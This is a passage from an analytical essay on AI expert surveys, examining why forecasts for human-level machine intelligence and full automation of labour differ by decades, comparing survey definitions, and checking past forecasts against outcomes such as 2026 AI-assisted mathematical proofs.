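It is reasonable to base a forecast for all occupations on the one that will be hardest to automate, since all occupations can't be automatable until the last one is. Respondents who get the HLMI question should also think about the hardest task, but nothing prompts them to, so they may picture typical tasks and forget that the question covers every task. If so, the series of questions about occupations helps people notice what the milestone requires, and the later date could be the more considered of the two. But asking people to pick a job that will resist automation may instead lead them to exaggerate how long automating it will take.

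The surveys' questions about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, might similarly have made HLMI seem close, but they can't be the main cause of the gap in 2016. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the gap was 77 years that year, even though those questions came after the one about HLMI in the survey's approximate order.

### Curves that run past the questions

Respondents in the fixed-years group estimated the chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 their median answer for 50 years was 10%. For many of them, the survey has no direct evidence of when they think the chance will reach 50%, so that date comes from the shape of the fitted curve. According to Adamczewski, the surveys' usual method gives an aggregate forecast that reaches 80% in 2843 for FAOL and in 2110 for HLMI. The 2843 date should not be read as anyone's considered forecast.

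Extrapolation makes the exact FAOL date unreliable but does not cause the gap. People in the fixed-probabilities group named their own 50% years, and in 2023 their medians for HLMI and FAOL were 50 years apart before any curve was fitted. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of each respondent's points, and the aggregate results barely changed.

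He found a bigger problem in how the FAOL forecasts are distributed. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities from the fitted curves cluster near 0% and near 100%. The aggregate passes 50% in 2116 largely because it averages forecasts that FAOL will almost certainly have happened by then with forecasts that it almost certainly won't have. The HLMI forecasts also vary widely, but never split this sharply.

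Two of these explanations fit the answers best: a narrow reading of "task" and the prompt to consider the hardest occupation. They may well work together, since a respondent who has just thought about AI researchers and chosen an even harder job is less likely to picture something small and well specified. We can't tell from the existing surveys how much each contributes, because the wording and the preceding questions always changed together.

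### One date for both questions

Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as versions of one question and combining the answers. He gives tasks and occupations equal weight, although more people answered about tasks, and uses the median of the individual curves instead of their average. This gives a 20% chance that machines could take over all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

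His main reason is practical. Readers will remember one number, and if the survey offers two, they can choose whichever suits them. He also points out that the survey's own analysts already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though those differ greatly. The comparison is only partly fair, because those two framings are logically equivalent whatever a respondent takes HLMI to mean, whereas tasks and occupations are equivalent only if she reads "task" broadly. If she reads it narrowly, 2073 is a compromise between dates for two different events and doesn't forecast either one.

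The data also can't justify the equal weighting. Adamczewski expresses only moderate confidence in combining the questions, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. He advises against quoting the 50% year alone and prefers to say that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range is a better summary than 2073 because it shows that the uncertainty spans more than half a century.

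### How the gap disappears from reports

Most works that cite a forecast from the survey give only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. In this small sample, seven works gave a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI forecast, and one gave both.

The survey team had noticed the problem earlier. In its announcement, *2022 AI expert survey results*, it led with 37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and admitted that this figure was "biasedly not including" the answers about FAOL. VentureBeat's article on the 2023 survey, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, also uses the HLMI forecast in its headline and mentions FAOL only in the body.

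*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review that wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, gives both dates but also misdefines HLMI when it discusses the 69-year difference. It uses Müller and Bostrom's definition, which refers to "most human professions", although the respondents had answered about every task. The two errors make the gap look natural, because machines should master most professions before all of them and a capability should exist before employers deploy it. Neither reason explains the gap under the correct definitions.

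### An experiment that could settle it

A future survey could separate the explanations by varying three things independently:

- whether the milestone refers to every task or every occupation
- whether respondents first date several examples and then the hardest one they can think of
- whether they are to assume that no major disruption occurs

This makes eight versions of the questionnaire. The 2023 survey collected 2,488 answers about HLMI and FAOL, enough for about 311 per version. That is more than three times the number of people who answered about FAOL in 2016.

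If the dates for "every task" moved towards 2116 once respondents had considered the hardest example, the preceding questions would help explain the gap. If respondents still gave much later dates for "every occupation" with everything else equal, the cause would be the word "occupation" itself. Some respondents could then be told that a whole occupation counts as a task. If the gap closed for them, a narrow reading of "task" would be the likely cause.

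To test the effect of adoption, the survey could instead ask for two dates, one for when machines could do all the work and one for when they will actually be doing it. People who can record the delay separately are less likely to include it in the first date. Asking the fixed-years group about 100 and 200 years as well would reduce the reliance on fitted curves.

The simplest addition would be to ask the same people both questions, point out that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, and let them revise their answers. Some might reject the implication and explain what they think a job involves besides tasks. The others would have to change at least one date, and their choice would show which forecast they held more firmly.

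## How well HLMI serves as a forecasting target

HLMI may be a poor forecasting target if its predicted date can move by decades when a question mentions occupations instead of tasks. Critics can also object that the date depends on the hardest task, that nobody could check the forecasts, that AI may have enormous effects before HLMI arrives, and that AI researchers aren't good at this kind of prediction. Two later surveys changed the definition in ways that address some of these objections. Some of AI researchers' narrower predictions can now be compared with what happened.

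### The hardest task sets the date

Under AI Impacts' definition, one exception is enough to postpone HLMI. Suppose that all work consisted of 100 tasks, that each had a 99% chance of being feasible for machines by 2060, and that the tasks were independent of each other. The chance that all 100 would be feasible by then is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

A forecaster could be nearly certain that machines will be able to do each task by 2060 and still think that HLMI will probably not exist by then, because HLMI requires machines to do all of them. If there were 100 tasks with independent outcomes, she would have to give each one about a 99.3% chance for HLMI to have an even chance. With 1,000 such tasks at 99% each, the chance of HLMI falls to about 0.004%.

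Real tasks aren't independent. Better robot hands would help with both laundry and wiring, and a machine that could do AI research might speed up progress on everything else. The more general AI progress is, the less the hardest task would delay HLMI. If all 100 tasks became feasible together or not at all, the chance of HLMI would be 99%, the same as for each task.

The strict "every" also avoids a problem with Müller and Bostrom's "most", which leaves open how many tasks a machine may fail at.

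### Nobody could score the forecast

HLMI is defined by what machines could do, whether or not anyone builds them, so there may be no result to check. The definition also doesn't specify a test or who would judge it. For the 39 narrow tasks in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues at least defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to. Even that requires judging a project that may never happen. HLMI also requires comparing costs, and nobody knows how much each operation would cost with a robot surgeon that no company has made.

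This matters less at the extremes. HLMI clearly hasn't arrived while no robot can wire a house, and if machines were doing nearly all work cheaply, few people would deny that it had arrived or was very close. People would disagree about the years in between, though there might be many such years.

A vague question can also be useful if the wording stays the same. The 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is informative because both groups answered the same question, whatever they took it to mean. Consistent wording makes the surveys a good record of how opinion changes, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the opinions are right.

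Even if HLMI were perfectly defined, it would provide only one outcome to check forecasts against. Checking whether events that a group calls 50% likely happen about half the time requires many forecasts with known outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Large effects may come first

An AI system could change the world while still failing at many tasks. The usual example is a system that automates AI research and so speeds up the development of its successors. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from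 AI. This group had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers, since the interviewers found some by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and others through personal recommendations.

The AI Impacts questionnaire gave respondents no natural way to record an expectation that technological progress would accelerate well before HLMI, for example ten years earlier. Grace and colleagues asked how likely the pace of progress was to increase dramatically within two years after HLMI and within 30 years after it. The median answers in 2023 were 20% for two years and 80% for 30 years.

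One can fairly defend the surveys as a whole by replying that HLMI was never supposed to mark the first large effect, and that they include separate questions about AI research, such as when a machine could conduct a machine learning study and write it up. But this defence doesn't help a reader who takes 2047 as the date by which governments and companies need to be ready.

### Two replacement definitions

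For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in late 2019, with a follow-up in March 2020 to correct a technical error. Their definition of HLMI replaced "every task" with "almost all tasks", meaning more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and required machines to do these better than the median person paid to do them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI in that survey, an AI system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters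 Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

| | AI Impacts | Zhang and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Economically relevant tasks | Useful non-physical tasks in non-physical occupations |
| Share required | All | More than 90% | At least 90% in each occupation |
| Human standard | "Human workers" | Median person paid for the task | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
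| Cost | Lower than for people | No condition | At most five times that of human labour |
| Who decides | Not specified | Not specified | More than half of the panel |
| 50% year | 2047 (2023 survey) | 2060 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

A 90% threshold largely removes the problem of the hardest task. In the example with 100 independent tasks, the chance that at least 90 are feasible by 2060 is above 99.99%, compared with 37% for all 100. But the threshold introduces a dispute about how to count tasks. Ninety per cent of tasks could mean 90% of the entries on a list, of the hours worked or of the wages paid, and the remaining 10% could include AI research or surgery.

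The forecasts give mixed evidence on whether the threshold matters to respondents. The aggregate forecast of the 289 people who answered about the new definition gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2060. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the corresponding 2016 date with their own method and got 2058. As in Walsh's survey, the easier milestone didn't produce an earlier date.

The later survey also repeated the original definition for people who had taken the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2076 date is 16 years after the one for the easier definition in the same survey, and a harder definition should get a later date. But the sample is small, the change since 2016 was not statistically significant, and different people answered about each definition.

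Rewording the question has also made some results harder to compare across years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 results, because the team had changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

LEAP's definition makes larger changes. It leaves out physical work, so it can be met without advances in robotics, but it no longer describes machines that can do everything people do. The 90% threshold applies within each occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate can still delay AGI. Because the standard is fixed at 2025, the target doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. The cost cap is a specific number, whereas AI Impacts says only "more cheaply", and it is more lenient. Requiring the system to be "commercially available" makes it easier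 to inspect, but would exclude one that a company kept for itself. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

Unlike HLMI, the LEAP question can be settled, because the panel's agreement decides it. But this means panellists have to predict when their colleagues will be convinced that the system exists, which could be years after it does, or before if they are too easily impressed.

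The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Unlike the 50% years in the AI Impacts surveys, the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. Including that chance gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and puts the 50% year in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

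### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often predicted poorly. They add that the answers differ so much that most must be far from the truth, and that even the group's combined answer may be unreliable if small changes in wording can shift the results by decades.

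The main defence of these surveys is that the average of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. But it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, however many people respond. The 17-year gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings in 2023 shows that such errors exist. More than 800 people answered under each framing, so personal errors should mostly have cancelled out, and at least one framing must have moved its group's date by eight and a half years or more.

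In the LEAP results, the superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and their median year was 2047, three years before the experts'. People chosen for their forecasting records therefore made similar forecasts to people chosen for their knowledge of AI. This agreement supports the experts' forecasts a little, but both groups could be making the same mistake.

Grace and colleagues claim only that AI researchers' views are one important piece of evidence, to be combined with others such as trends in AI performance and economic models. The objection does not refute that claim. Learning more about the respondents' forecasting skill requires checking forecasts whose dates have passed.

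### Mathematics arrived early

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added a question about when an AI system, given a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". According to VentureBeat, the aggregate forecast gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. That was about three years later than the forecast for HLMI and about 20 years later than the forecast for an AI writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list.

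A machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that has defeated all of them. The respondents could therefore expect machines to do every task before they can do this one without contradicting themselves. That order does show how hard they thought the problem was.

AI reached this level of mathematics within about three years. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian Magazine). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. On November 20 Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician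 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

People guided some of this work heavily. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' summary in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he started in a simpler area of mathematics, then moved the search to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that the collaboration took months and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. How much human direction the Navier–Stokes result involved is disputed.

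Claude had far less help in August, when Anthropic asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed and directed 60 other copies of itself, while the staff offered little more than encouragement. It produced a new partial result, but the mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from there to a full proof.

The Riemann proof therefore doesn't meet the survey's wording, which rules out further human input. Still, the respondents' date of 2050 now looks decades too late. The task was to solve any one problem from a list, and AI in 2026 was much closer to doing that without help than their forecast implied. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved such a problem, which is hard to defend whether or not AI can write one yet.

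Others were surprised too. Shortly before the proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, as Williams recounts. The miss on mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that AI researchers are worse than others at forecasting AI progress.

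### Other forecasts that have come due

The 2016 respondents did better on language. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that they gave AI a 50% chance of translating as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages by 2024, and of writing high-school essays by 2026. Large language models reached that level of translation at about the predicted time and were writing good school essays by 2023, around three years early. The 2023 respondents thought fine-tuning an existing language model and building a website that takes payments were each at least 50% likely to be feasible for AI by 2028, and AI agents can already do both.

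These examples aren't enough to measure the forecasts' accuracy. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before their 50% years and half after, and early arrivals are the easiest to notice. House wiring, for example, has a 50% year of about 2040, so it can't be counted as late until then.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has scored a more complete set of forecasts, from a survey that the AI Digest website ran on what would happen by the end of 2025:

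| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
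| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although OpenAI's new o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey. Scores on Cybench and OSWorld rose faster than expected, and revenue was nearly double the forecast.

The 421 forecasters were a very different group from the AI Impacts respondents. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and many were early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, under the AI Impacts definition. Their good benchmark forecasts can't be credited to the conference authors who gave 2047. It is also much easier to forecast a benchmark one year ahead, starting from a recent score, than to forecast a milestone decades away.

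### From narrow tasks to HLMI

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't validate a forecaster's HLMI date. Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that their forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. The two groups disagreed less about the next year's scores than about how far AI with high scores would still be from doing every task.

The AI Impacts respondents don't seem to have tied their HLMI forecasts closely to their forecasts for narrow tasks. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% year moved 14 years earlier for HLMI but later for 15 of the 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and an average of one year earlier for the narrow tasks. Distant dates have more room to move, which may help explain the difference in size between 2022 and 2023 but can't explain why the forecasts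 moved in opposite directions over the longer period.

By definition, HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task. Early success on any other task doesn't change that date unless the same methods also help with the last one. For example, a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis would bring HLMI closer only if the methods behind it also worked for nursing, management or house wiring.

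Mathematics may be unusual in this respect, because a computer can check a proof and give an AI system immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded. Williams raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that AI could solve the hardest problems there while struggling to plan a wedding. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. If he is right, the proof matters for HLMI indirectly, because AI systems that are better at research could then work on the tasks that have no such test.
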